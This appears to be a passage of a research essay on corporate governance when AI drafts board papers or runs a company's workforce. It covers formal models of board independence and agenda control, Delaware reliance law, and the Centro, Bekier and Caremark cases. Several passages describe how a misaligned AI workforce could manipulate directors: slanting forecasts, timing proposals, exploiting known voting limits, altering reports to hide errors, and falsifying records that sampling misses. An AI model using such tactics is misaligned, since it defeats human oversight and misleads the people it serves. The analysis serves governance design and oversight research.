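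Armour and Eidenmüller worried most about companies with no human directors. A company that keeps its human directors but replaces everyone below them with AI is in some ways harder to deal with. Its directors still owe duties and sign documents, so it looks properly supervised from outside.

Their account of assisted management applies almost unchanged to this company. The fewer people work there, the more depends on how the board chooses systems, measures and goals. Unlike the founders of a fully self-driving corporation, human directors can change a goal after seeing the results, so they don't have to get it right in advance. This helps when a target is badly chosen, provided the harm shows up somewhere the directors look.

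The claim that conflicts between owners and managers will fade does not apply to a corporation with a human board and an AI workforce. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it assumes that α, the agreement between the board's interests and those of its subordinates, is close to 1 once the board has specified its goal properly. If the AI workforce has other goals, the conflict returns, and some of the usual remedies no longer work. Möslein observed that bonuses and damages claims are unlikely to influence a machine that has no use for money.

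Liability can still influence directors, because they have savings, reputations and consciences. A frightened director can pay for an outside test or refuse to automate a dangerous plant, but fear won't help directors understand a report that is beyond them. The threat is also limited. Armour and Eidenmüller note that American directors are liable for poor oversight only when the failure is bad enough to call their good faith into question, and the law further protects directors who rely on reports.

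Insurance looks more promising. An insurer has money at stake, and it learns about accidents from victims, whose claims the AI workforce cannot easily rewrite. But if many of its customers ran on the same model, one fault could lead to claims from all of them at once, and the insurer might refuse to cover that risk. Insurance against harm to outsiders would also not cover the case where the workforce steered the company away from what its owners wanted without breaking the law or injuring anyone. "Algorithmic failure" also excludes this case, because it covers only unlawful acts.

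Delaware's trial could produce small versions of this arrangement. If a corporation owned an AIC, the parent's human directors would oversee a business run by an AI agent. The agent would have to record every action, and if the agent were gone, the parent would have to run the business until it appointed another. Fasken asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. The committee running the trial could demand records from the parent and would have to publish a final report, but the records would not be public.

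## Formal models of what reaches the board and who sets its options

A chief executive who takes a hard decision to the board gets advice but also shows that she could not handle it alone. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, examine what happens when she can privately ask an AI system instead. In the August 2026 version of their working paper, they conclude that shareholders would respond by choosing a less independent board, and that more failing executives would keep their jobs.

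### The cost of asking for help

The model covers two periods. In each, the chief executive works to find an opportunity, such as an acquisition, and then assesses it. The difficulty of the assessment and her knowledge are both random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Her assessment is correct if her knowledge at least matches the difficulty, which happens half the time. She knows neither number, but she can check her assessment and find out whether it is wrong.

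In the model, an executive who fails to solve a problem with a deal can ask the board for help. The directors can solve any problem, but helping her takes time from their routine compliance work, which sometimes costs the company as much as the deal would earn. Asking also reveals that she failed. On average, an executive who solved her first problem will solve two-thirds of later ones, while one who failed will solve a third and an untried replacement will solve half. A board that is free to replace her will therefore dismiss any executive who asks for help.

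Shareholders foresee this when they choose the board. Ferreira and Li represent the board's independence by π, the probability that it will be willing to dismiss her. Let s be the board's success rate when it helps, w her bonus for a successful deal, and J the value she puts on keeping her job. She will ask for help only if

s·w + (1 − π)·J ≥ J, which means π ≤ s·w / J.

The left side of the first inequality is what she can expect if she asks. If she stays silent, she loses the bonus but keeps the job, which is worth J. If the board is too independent, she stays silent, and a deal the directors could have rescued fails.

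AI makes silence more attractive. If it solves a share κ of the problems that defeat her, silence is worth κ·w + J, and the limit on the board's independence falls to

π ≤ (s − κ)·w / J.

The table applies Ferreira and Li's formulas to the values they use in their graphs. A successful deal is worth 1, the board's success rate is 0.6, the job is worth 0.048 to the chief executive, and the effort of finding a deal is equivalent to her losing 0.02.

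| | Chance of dismissal if she asks for help | Bonus | Profit over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 0.040 | 1.565 |
| AI solves 20% of the problems that defeat her | 28% | 0.033 | 1.563 |
| The same AI also makes her 50% more capable | 23% | 0.027 | 1.700 |

In the second row, the chance of dismissal would have to fall to 33 per cent even if her bonus stayed the same. But a safer job makes her willing to work for less, so shareholders cut the bonus. She then has less to gain from a successful deal and needs still more security before she will ask. The lower pay cancels out the extra security, so she ends up no better off.

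Profit changes by only about 0.1 per cent, although the board has lost almost half its independence. In the third row, profit is nearly 9 per cent higher than without AI. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real companies, but they suggest that shareholders who watch profits might never notice that the board had weakened, or might not mind.

The result also depends on a limit on severance pay. If shareholders could pay the chief executive enough to leave, she could admit failure without losing out, and they could choose a fully independent board whenever replacing her was worth more to the company than the job was to her. Ferreira and Li justify the limit by citing American tax rules, which in effect cap severance at three times base salary, and proxy advisers, which advise investors how to vote. Three years' salary would still persuade many executives to leave, so the problem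 should be worst where the job is worth far more than that to the executive.

A more capable AI and the chief executive would together leave few problems unsolved. Half of all problems exceed her knowledge, so a share of (1 − κ)/2 would remain unsolved. If κ is 0.8 and the AI does not otherwise raise her skill, that share is 10 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

She might still consult the board about every problem she failed to solve herself. As long as the directors give better advice than the AI, shareholders can make the board friendly enough for her to prefer asking it. The AI then weakens the board just by being available. But with κ at 0.8, the directors would need a success rate above 80 per cent. The directors in the table succeed 60 per cent of the time, so she would use the AI and they would hear about none of these problems. The company would fail on 10 per cent of its deals, compared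 with 20 per cent when the board helped, so the directors would have no reason to suspect from its results that they were missing anything.

### If the board uses AI too

AI could make the directors better advisers, which would give the chief executive more reason to consult them and let shareholders choose a more independent board. But the same progress would probably also make AI a better private alternative for her. Suppose the directors' success rate rises from 60 to 70 per cent, while AI becomes able to solve 10 per cent of the problems she cannot solve herself. The directors' lead over the AI is still 60 points, yet π falls from 50 to about 45 per cent, because shareholders again cut the bonus.

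Monitoring would increase only if AI helped the directors considerably more than it helped the chief executive. Ferreira thinks this is unlikely. In an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), he points out that chief executives use AI daily, while most independent directors work part-time.

Directors might also use AI to find problems that the chief executive has not told them about. In the model, this makes no difference. If the directors discover a problem, they solve it and may dismiss her, just as they would have if she had asked for help. Shareholders have already made sure that she prefers to ask, so the risk of discovery does not change her choice.

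This result assumes that directors treat an executive who hid a problem no more harshly than one who admitted it. Ferreira and Li accept that contracts penalising proven concealment would make her more open, but consider the problems too complex to specify in a contract. Even without such a contract, real directors are likely to be angrier about a cover-up than about a request for help, so AI inspection would probably do more good than the model suggests.

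Access to the AI's records could help more, because the whole effect depends on the consultation being private. If the directors could see every question she put to the AI, asking it would reveal as much as asking them. By the same formulas, π would return to 50 per cent in the second row of the table. But she could avoid this by using a personal account, and in an AI-run corporation the AI workforce would probably keep the records itself.

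### From adviser to workforce

In this model, only a human who wants to keep her job has something to hide. The AI has no goals and conceals nothing from its user. A board could therefore lose information and independence even if no AI system is misaligned, and better alignment would not prevent that.

In the main version of the model, only humans can find deals. Ferreira and Li also consider an AI that sometimes finds them by itself. While it does so rarely, the bonus and the board's independence both rise, because shareholders must pay the chief executive more to search instead of leaving the search to the AI. Once the AI finds deals often enough, paying her to search is no longer worthwhile. Both then fall to zero, which means shareholders choose a board that never dismisses her. Ferreira and Li call this case less realistic, but it is the closest their model comes to describing an AI-run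 corporation.

The same inequality can describe an AI workforce that reports to a board, although Ferreira and Li do not apply it that way. An AI system that placed no value on remaining in use (J = 0) would lose nothing by reporting its failures, however independent the board was. If it wanted to remain in use but did not care whether the company's projects succeeded (w = 0), it would report failures only to a board that would never replace it. The directors would then have nothing to offer the system in return for honesty and would have to get their information elsewhere.

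Chen and Han (2026), whose model Ferreira and Li summarise, assume that the chief executive is biased rather than possibly incompetent. Their *When Corporate AI Adoption Backfires* concludes that AI can worsen her conflict with shareholders, because more detailed and precise data give her more room to make biased decisions. For example, an executive who likes running a large company could use better forecasts to find the acquisitions that suit her and are easiest to defend. Firms can limit the damage by changing her contract, but this is costly, and AI may reduce profits overall.

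A biased executive may willingly bring her plans to every board meeting. Her influence then comes from choosing what the directors vote on.

### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power this choice gives the proposer. They considered American communities where an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that residents can only approve or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law. The official wants to spend as much as possible, so he proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to that level.

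The same reasoning applies to a board. Suppose its directors are deciding how much to expand the company's factories. They want to expand capacity by 4 per cent, the proposer wants 10 per cent, and capacity will stay the same if they do nothing. If the directors care only about how far the result is from 4 per cent, they find no expansion and 8 per cent equally good, and will accept anything in between. The proposer therefore offers 8 per cent. Although the directors vote freely and have accurate information, they end up no better off than if nobody had proposed anything.

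If the proposer can convince them that capacity will shrink by 1 per cent without a new plan, perhaps because machines are wearing out, they will accept anything up to 9 per cent.

| What directors expect if they refuse | Most they will accept | What the proposer offers | Distance from the directors' ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| −1 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
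| 4 | 4 | Nothing | 0 |

If the forecast of −1 is false, the directors have voted for something worse than leaving the factories alone, since 9 is further from their ideal than 0. In the top row, the proposer could get 11 but proposes 10, its own ideal.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on the new one, even though a standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the old one's condition.

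They also saw a problem with zero-base budgeting, in which a programme starts from nothing at each review and has to justify its whole budget again. This is meant to control spending, but if the programme is essential, legislators may approve almost any budget rather than leave it with none. A board could make the same mistake by letting its AI workforce's authority expire every year unless the directors renewed it. If refusal would stop the factories, the directors would probably accept whatever terms came with the renewal. A tolerable fallback, such as another year on the old terms, would leave them freer to refuse.

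Rosenthal (2012), who helped create the setter model, writes in *The Setter Model* that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. It has one proposer and one vote, and the proposer knows exactly what the voters will accept. A less certain proposer has to ask for less. If the directors' limit is equally likely to be 6 or 8, an offer of 8 has a 50 per cent chance of failing and leaving capacity at 0, so the result would be 6 away from the proposer's target on average. An offer of 6 is sure to pass and is only 4 away.

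Directors could therefore gain by keeping their limits to themselves, because a misaligned AI workforce that knew those limits could get the board to approve more of what it wanted. But an aligned workforce could serve the directors better the more they explained what they wanted. A workforce that had read years of minutes and emails would probably know their limits anyway.

Agenda control has worked on at least one real group. In *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977), Michael Levine and Charles Plott reported that they designed the agenda a flying club used to choose its fleet of aircraft, and that the members voted for the fleet the agenda was meant to produce. They relied on the order of the questions, not on a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so their result supports the general idea of agenda control more than it supports the numbers above.

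### Strategy options drafted by AI

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the fallback and the proposer cannot change it. In an AI-run corporation, the AI workforce would draft both the plan and the forecast of what would happen without it. It could then move the directors from 8 to 9 in two ways. It could slant the forecast, though an outside engineer could discover this by inspecting the machines. Or it could wait until the machines really were wearing out before bringing the plan to the board. The forecast would then be accurate, so checking it would not help. The directors would need a rule requiring such decisions to reach them months before the deadline.

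An AI workforce told to maximise growth would have the same reason to offer 8, and could explain its reasoning openly if asked, so none of this requires a hidden goal.

A longer list of options may not give the directors more choice. If the board pack contains plans to expand by 8, 9 and 12 per cent, they will choose 8 per cent and may think they have been cautious.

### Directors who add options

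In the model, the simplest remedy is to let any director propose a plan for 4 per cent. The board then adopts that plan, and the original proposer's advantage disappears entirely. The Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied rarely saw a second option, but AI tools could make it much easier for a director to draft one.

But somebody also has to estimate what the alternative would cost and achieve. If the director asks the AI workforce to do this, the workforce can make 4 look like a poor plan without removing it from the list. It then influences the decision by evaluating the options instead of choosing them. The remedy works best for decisions that directors can assess from their own experience, such as whether to enter a country they know well, and worst for technical ones.

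Directors can also send a plan back and ask for a better one. This helps only if the proposer believes they will keep refusing, which is harder to believe as a deadline approaches. Repeated proposals can also harm a divided board. Suppose three directors each favour a different company division, and the divisions split a $9 million budget equally. The proposer wants the money for its own project, and each proposal that passes becomes the new status quo.

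| | Division A | Division B | Division C | Proposer's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| After vote 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After vote 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| After vote 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Each proposal passes because it gives two of the three directors more than they had just before the vote. After three votes, every division has less than it started with and the project has two-thirds of the money.

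The directors in this example consider only the vote in front of them, but foresight need not protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models voters who anticipate later proposals and a proposer that cannot bind itself to future ones. The proposer still gets its favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point. This result holds when there are many ways to trade one voter's interests against another's, as in dividing a budget, but it does not carry over to a united board choosing a single number, as in the factory example.

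Directors owe their duties to the company, not to a favourite division, so most boards should be less exposed than this. But they do disagree about risk, timing and which businesses to keep, and a system that drafted every proposal could learn which majority to seek on each. A rule against reopening a settled budget within the year would block the sequence in the table after one vote, though some mistakes would then last longer.

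### An independent second draft

Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between proposers would give voters exactly what they want or leave the original proposer with some of its power. In the factory example, the answer depends on what the second drafter wants.

Suppose the board commissions a second plan from another drafter and chooses between the two. If the second drafter is a copy of the AI workforce's model and shares its target of 10, it has no reason to offer less than 8, so the directors get the same result. A drafter with a target of 6 would offer 6, which the directors prefer to 8. The AI workforce could not then get more than 6, because the directors would have something better than the status quo to fall back on. For the same reason, a false forecast about doing nothing would no longer affect the decision.

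A second drafter would be useful even if it did not share the directors' aims and had the opposite bias to the first. If it wanted to shrink the company, each drafter would have to move towards 4 to beat the other's plan. The board could also hire an outside firm and pay it only if the board chose its plan, which would give the firm a reason to aim for 4. But the firm would profit just as much from a plan that only looked like 4, so the directors would still need a way to judge what each plan would do.

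A second drafter that depends on the AI workforce's records has the same weakness as a director who sends an idea to be costed. If the records understate demand in a market the workforce wants to leave, both drafters may recommend leaving it. To be independent, the second drafter would need a different model and some data from outside the company, such as customers' orders or an engineer's inspection. That costs money, so boards would probably reserve it for a few large decisions. A workforce that knew which decisions those were could put its preferred changes into the others.

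Directors who cannot judge a plan can look for other clues. Lupia (1992) studied referendums in which voters are unsure what the proposer wants. In that model, it costs money to get a proposal on the ballot, and credible groups may endorse one side. Voters can learn from the cost because nobody would pay it for a trivial gain, but an AI workforce can draft a hundred plans for almost nothing. Endorsements should be more useful to directors. A lender with its own engineers might offer to finance an expansion of 4 per cent but refuse to finance one of 8 per cent, and the directors could learn something from the refusal even if they could not follow the analysis in either plan.

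## Legal rules on when directors may rely on reports

Company law lets directors rely on reports instead of working everything out themselves. If a report misleads them, they can often avoid liability by showing that they relied on it in good faith. This reliance defence affects how much a board has to check before it votes, which matters most when AI systems write all the reports.

### The conditions in section 141(e)

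Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. It also protects good-faith reliance on reports from anyone else, if the company selected that person with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within the person's professional or expert competence.

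The legislature wrote these conditions with human authors in mind. The table applies them to three kinds of AI-generated report, and its answers are inferences from the statute's wording.

| Condition | An officer adopts the report | A vendor supplies it | No human has checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered source | Yes, as the officer's own report | Probably, as the vendor company's report | Doubtful, unless it counts as a company record |
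| Good faith | Yes, unless directors know the officer signs without reading | Yes, unless something should have made them suspicious | Harder, if they know nobody checked |
| Reasonable belief in competence | Not required for officers | Depends on the vendor's results on similar questions | Not required for records; otherwise depends on tests of the system |
| Careful selection | Not required for officers | Required | Not required for records; otherwise depends on who chose the system |

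An AI system is neither an officer nor an employee, and probably not a "person" either, so its report normally needs a human or a company to present it. A chief executive can do this by putting an AI draft in the board pack, just as chief executives have always presented their staff's work. But a chief executive can present a draft without checking it. Mojica's *AI In The C-Suite* describes two American lawyers who submitted judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by them after judges questioned whether they existed. The lawyers were sanctioned, but a board may never learn that its chief executive has made the same mistake.

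The statute's reference to records could matter more in an AI-run corporation than in any other. The AI workforce would write the ledgers, test logs and minutes, and a director who relies on records needs only good faith. A director who relied on an unchecked AI report might therefore be protected more easily if the report counted as a company record than if it counted as an outside expert's work. A court could well reject this reading, because it would let companies avoid the conditions for experts by filing an expert's report as a record. Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company might offer another route to protection, since a report from a legal entity could count as the work of a "person".

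Good faith depends partly on what the directors know. If they know that the chief executive approves 400 pages in ten minutes, they cannot honestly treat the approval as a check. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023), a legal casebook, adds that reliance has to be reasonable as well as honest.

An adviser has to be competent in the subject it is asked about. A system that forecasts demand well may give poor advice on pension law, so a board would want test results for each kind of work. However, a misaligned system could pass every such test. The statute mentions an expert's competence but not the expert's aims, although careful selection would normally include asking about conflicts of interest.

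It also becomes harder to show that a model was selected with reasonable care. A company might test a model carefully in January, only for the provider to replace it in June. If the AI workforce chose the replacement, the directors would have to argue that software had exercised reasonable care on the company's behalf.

### Two readings of the statute

The broad reading treats AI as one more tool that officers use to prepare information. Irvin, Tucker and colleagues propose in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* that companies write this reading into the contracts in which they promise to cover their directors' legal costs and losses. Under their draft, a director who relied on information from officers would count as acting in good faith even if AI had created all of that information. They add that directors would still have a duty of oversight. Uebler (2010) also favours broad protection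 in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, though for directors who take expert advice on deals in which they have a personal interest.

The narrow reading is based on the board's duty to have a working system of information. Irvin and colleagues warn that if nobody at a company can understand the AI behind its most important decisions, a court could find that the board had no such system, which would expose directors to a failure-of-oversight suit.

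The broad reading seems right for a single report. Directors already rely on actuarial and engineering models that none of them could reconstruct, and other people in the company can usually spot a strange result. An AI-run corporation would not have those other people, so the narrow reading is stronger there. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the implications of AI for directors' duties as under-studied.

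### Two cases on the limits of reliance

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the directors' defence that they had relied on reports. Jerome Van Gorkom, the head of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, had negotiated its sale at $55 a share. The directors approved the sale after a two-hour meeting that included a 20-minute talk by Van Gorkom. They had no written valuation, had not read the merger agreement and did not ask how he had set the price. The finance chief told them that $55 was at the low end of the fair range, but he had studied whether a buyout was feasible, not what the company was worth.

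The court found the directors grossly negligent, even though the price was far above the market price. It held that a report must be relevant to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". An AI workforce could now supply the missing paperwork, such as a 200-page valuation, within minutes, but the directors would still need to ask where the central number came from.

*Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) shows how hard it is to overcome the defence when there is a real expert. Disney's board, advised by a pay expert, had hired Michael Ovitz as president on terms that paid him about $140 million when he left after 14 months. Shareholders complained that neither the expert nor the directors had calculated the cost of dismissing him early.

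The court listed what shareholders could allege, with specific facts, to get past the board's reliance on an expert:

- the directors did not actually rely on the expert;
- they did not rely in good faith;
- they did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence;
- they were at fault for a careless choice of expert;
- they missed something important and available that was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said;
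- the decision was so bad that it amounted to waste or fraud.

The shareholders had not done this, though the court let them try again. The directors eventually won after a trial.

The fifth item is the most useful to shareholders of an AI-run corporation. If a board pack recommended a ten-year supply contract but left out the cost of ending it early, the directors should notice without any technical knowledge. They would be much less likely to notice a slightly false estimate of how long a machine will last, and a court would probably not blame them for missing it.

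### Why careless directors seldom pay

Delaware's courts start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors decided in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interest. *The Delaware Way*, on the state's Delaware Corporate Law website, describes this as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. To overcome the presumption by arguing that directors were uninformed, shareholders must prove gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake.

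Directors now rarely pay anything, even for gross negligence. The Trans Union case settled for $23.5 million, most of which the insurers and the buyer paid, but it alarmed boards across the country. In 1986 Delaware enacted section 102(b)(7), which lets companies add an exculpation clause to their charters that frees directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, deliberate lawbreaking or improper personal gain.

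Suppose a company's AI workforce drafts an acquisition, the board approves it without reading the papers, and the company loses $500 million. If shareholders prove gross negligence but not bad faith, an exculpation clause means the directors owe nothing. Shareholders might still have persuaded a court to block the deal before it closed, because the clause only protects directors from paying damages.

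There is a reasonable case for this leniency. A director who earns $300,000 a year could not cover a $500 million loss, and if liable for one, would refuse either the job or any risky decision. But the leniency also means that the threat of liability does little to make directors read the reports they rely on.

The chief executive is more exposed to liability than the directors. Section 141(e) protects members of the board and its committees, not officers acting as officers. Since 2022, an exculpation clause can also cover senior officers, but not against claims brought by the company or by shareholders on its behalf. A chief executive who carelessly adopts AI reports could therefore be liable even when the directors who relied on them are not.

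Companies also buy insurance for their directors. When Irvin and colleagues wrote, these policies had no standard exclusion for AI but usually excluded deliberate fraud. An insurer might try to use the fraud exclusion against directors who took their fees and left all their work to an AI tool. Irvin and colleagues suggest that directors publicly disclose that they use AI, which would help them keep their cover without requiring any more checking.

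### The Centro accounts

Australian law is stricter about financial statements. On 6 September 2007 the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, approved annual accounts that listed large short-term debts as long-term. The figures below, in Australian dollars, are from the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011).

| Interest-bearing debt due within a year | In the accounts | Correct figure |
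|---|---|---|
| Centro Properties | $1,097 million | $2,611 million |
| Centro Retail | $0 | $598 million |

The Centro Properties accounts also did not disclose that the group had guaranteed about US$1.75 billion of an associated company's short-term debts after the financial year ended.

The corporate regulator, ASIC, sued the chief executive, the finance chief and six non-executive directors. Nobody accused the directors of dishonesty, and Justice Middleton called them intelligent, experienced and conscientious. They argued that they had relied on competent managers and on their auditor, PwC, which had cleared the accounts. Staff and auditors had found a debt-classification error in the preliminary figures and corrected it without telling the directors. The group's financial statements for the year ran to more than 3,000 pages, and an experienced auditor testified that non-executives would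 rarely catch such a mistake.

The judge accepted most of these facts and still found against the directors. The accounts included a plain-English explanation that a debt was short-term unless the group had a right to delay repayment for at least 12 months. The directors had also received monthly reports on the group's borrowing. They needed only to compare the accounts with what they already knew and ask why the figures did not match.

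He did not require them to check every figure or master every accounting standard. They could delegate the preparation of the accounts, but the law made each director responsible for approving them, so each had to read and understand them. He held that a board can control the information it receives and could have prevented an overload of paper. If there was a lot to read, the directors might need more time. The volume might excuse inattention to less important documents, but not to the financial statements.

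A board with an AI workforce could follow this advice by ordering a shorter board pack, but someone would still have to choose what to leave out. Centro's directors complained that ASIC relied on two pages about Centro Retail's debt in a pack of more than 1,180, and that the business plan's executive summary had omitted the point. The monthly reports also gave the average time until Centro Properties' debts fell due, which was between 3 and 4.7 years. An average in that range can suggest there is no immediate problem even when much of the debt is due soon. For example, a group that owes half its debt in six months and half in seven years has an average of 3.75 years.

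The comparison the judge wanted can reveal an error only if the documents disagree. Centro's managers had, in effect, given the directors both the wrong accounts and the information needed to correct them. An honest AI workforce would probably have noticed the mismatch and fixed the accounts, but one with goals of its own could have changed the monthly reports to match the wrong accounts.

Another part of the judgment fits AI better than Delaware's statute does. It quotes an earlier judge's list of factors that make reliance reasonable, including an honest belief that the person relied on is both trustworthy and competent. A board with evidence only of its AI workforce's skill would satisfy only the competence part of this factor.

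The penalties were light. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey (No 2)* (2011), the judge refused to excuse the directors and fined the chief executive, Andrew Scott, $30,000. The finance chief was banned from managing companies for two years, while the six non-executives received only formal declarations and had to pay a share of the legal costs, according to Bright Law's *Centro directors penalty (ASIC v Healey)*. ASIC had asked for three-year bans and $100,000 fines for the two executives, according to *Former Centro CEO Andrew Scott escapes boardroom ban but cops fine* (Schlesinger, 2011). Two of the non-executives stayed on Centro's board, according to InvestSMART.

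### A court discusses AI and board papers

In March 2026 the same court decided *ASIC v Bekier*, which *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first Australian case to deal with AI in a board setting. Star Entertainment, a casino operator, had disguised that customers were using Chinese bank cards to pay for gambling. The chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the general counsel, Paula Martin, did not tell the board that the company had given its bank misleading statements, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). The court found that both had breached their duties, and later fined and disqualified them.

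The non-executive directors won. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that they were entitled to expect the two executives to warn them of serious risks. Their board packs contained some of the relevant information, but sometimes in an appendix or in understated language. The outcome differs from Centro's partly because the law makes each director personally responsible for approving the accounts, and partly because Centro's directors already had the facts they needed.

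Justice Lee accepted that directors could use AI to condense and analyse board papers if they did so openly and in a controlled manner, but not as a substitute for their own judgement. The law firm Holding Redlich reads the judgment as calling for transparency about how AI condenses the material, whether management uses it to prepare board papers or directors use it to read them. Justice Lee's remarks do not settle whether a director can safely rely on a report that AI wrote and nobody checked.

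Star's directors could rely on their executives because those executives were legally responsible for passing on warnings. A court cannot disqualify an AI system, however. If the system puts a warning in an appendix and the chief executive never sees it, perhaps nobody has breached a duty, because the directors relied on the chief executive, who relied on the system.

### The right to inspect the records

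Section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role as a director, so a suspicious director does not have to wait for the next board pack. If the company objects, it has to prove that the purpose is improper. Each director holds this right individually and can use it without persuading the rest of the board.

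If AI wrote the company's records, a director's right to inspect them is most useful for papers that came from outsiders, such as bank statements, customers' letters and suppliers' invoices, provided the director gets the originals and not copies that the AI workforce has selected. The right covers the company's records, so it may not extend to the model provider's files on how it trained and tested the system.

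Random sampling is much better at finding widespread honest errors than a few deliberate ones. If one record in 100 is wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad record. If the AI workforce has falsified one record in 100,000, the chance is about 0.3 per cent, and the director would still have to recognise the false one. Inspection is a poor way to find such rare falsifications unless a complaint or an accident suggests where to look.

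### Checking and the record of checking

Courts judge directors mainly by evidence such as minutes, advisers' reports and the length of a meeting. This evidence used to be fairly good because it took effort to produce. An AI system can now quickly draft probing questions, answer them and write minutes of the discussion. The resulting file would look much better than Trans Union's, even if no director had seriously considered voting no.

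A&O Shearman's *ASIC v Bekier a landmark Australian decision* notes that sparse records helped Star's non-executive directors, because ASIC could not establish what they had known. The firm warns directors against relying on sparse records.

Finding a problem can also be legally riskier than missing it. If a director commissions an outside test of the AI workforce, receives a warning and does nothing, shareholders can allege bad faith, which an exculpation clause does not cover. A director who never commissioned the test was probably careless at worst, and the clause covers carelessness. This gives directors a reason to avoid testing, but a complete failure to monitor can itself amount to bad faith, and directors also care about their reputations and their companies.

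On balance, the rules reward directors for real checking when the warning is already in front of them, as it was at Centro, and otherwise mostly for following a respectable procedure. Courts could encourage real checking in more cases, without new legislation, by treating reliance on an AI workforce as reasonable only if someone independent of it had recently tested its reports against outside evidence. Directors would then have a legal reason to pay for the test, though they would still need to understand the result.

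## Court cases on failures that did not reach the board

The reliance defence, which protects directors who trusted a report, gives little protection to directors who never arranged to receive one. Shareholders can bring a separate claim against those directors, named after *In re Caremark* (1996), in which the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a health-care company whose staff had allegedly paid doctors to refer patients. Delaware's Supreme Court endorsed the *Caremark* test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a suit against a bank's directors.

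A Caremark claim alleges either that the directors completely failed to set up any system for reporting or control, or that they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, usually by ignoring a clear warning (a "red flag"). In both cases, shareholders must prove bad faith, which means the directors knew they were not doing their job. Gross negligence is not enough, and shareholders rarely prove bad faith. The Caremark court called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

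The claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must allege specific facts showing a substantial likelihood that most of the directors are liable. The judge generally assumes that these allegations are true. The rulings on Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing all come from this stage, before any witness had testified, so they record what shareholders claimed and what the board papers contained.

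### Listeria at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, so it depended on customers trusting that its food was safe. Chief Justice Strine's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) sets out what people at each level of the company allegedly knew before listeria, a dangerous bacterium, contaminated its ice cream.

Former workers told reporters that managers had ignored complaints about the Texas factory. One said he was ordered to pour ice cream and fruit that had dripped off his machine into a later mix. From 2009, federal and state inspectors also repeatedly found problems, such as condensation dripping into cartons, and raised some of them directly with the chief executive, Paul Kruse. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014.

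The directors heard none of this. In January 2014 an outside laboratory reported two positive results for the Oklahoma factory within five days. The minutes of the board's meeting later that month do not mention them. In April a manager told the board about "a good report" from the Texas environmental regulator, and in September he said that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. Both statements may have been accurate, but Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) lists the board's one-sided information about food safety among the failings the court identified.

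South Carolina's health department alerted its counterpart in Texas, which notified Blue Bell of positive listeria tests on 13 February 2015. The board met six days later and still did not discuss listeria. It first heard about the problem after a limited recall had begun. Three people died, and Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

A lower court had dismissed the suit because Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside testing and regular reports to the board on operations. The Supreme Court reversed because nothing required managers to report to the board on food safety. Earlier reports might not have been enough, though, because once the directors knew about the recall, they left the response to management and passed a resolution supporting the chief executive.

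### Trial results at Clovis

At Clovis Oncology, the directors allegedly had the crucial information and failed to act on it. The company was testing a lung cancer drug, and the trial's rules counted a tumour as responding only if a later scan confirmed the response. Managers knew that many responses were unconfirmed, but they included them in the results they gave to the board and investors. In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration insisted on confirmed responses. The response rate fell from about 60 to about 30 per cent, and the share price collapsed.

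In October 2019 the Court of Chancery let the claim proceed under the second branch. The board included experts, and the shareholders alleged that the directors understood the rules and saw reports showing that managers were not following them. More reporting would not have helped these directors much. They needed to ask what the percentage counted, much as Centro's directors needed to ask which debts were short-term.

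### Boeing before and after its reforms

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing later admitted to prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator, the FAA, about the software, although a jury acquitted one of them. Senior managers had many broader warnings. In 2015, for example, Boeing agreed to pay the FAA $12 million over problems that included quality control and safety procedures.

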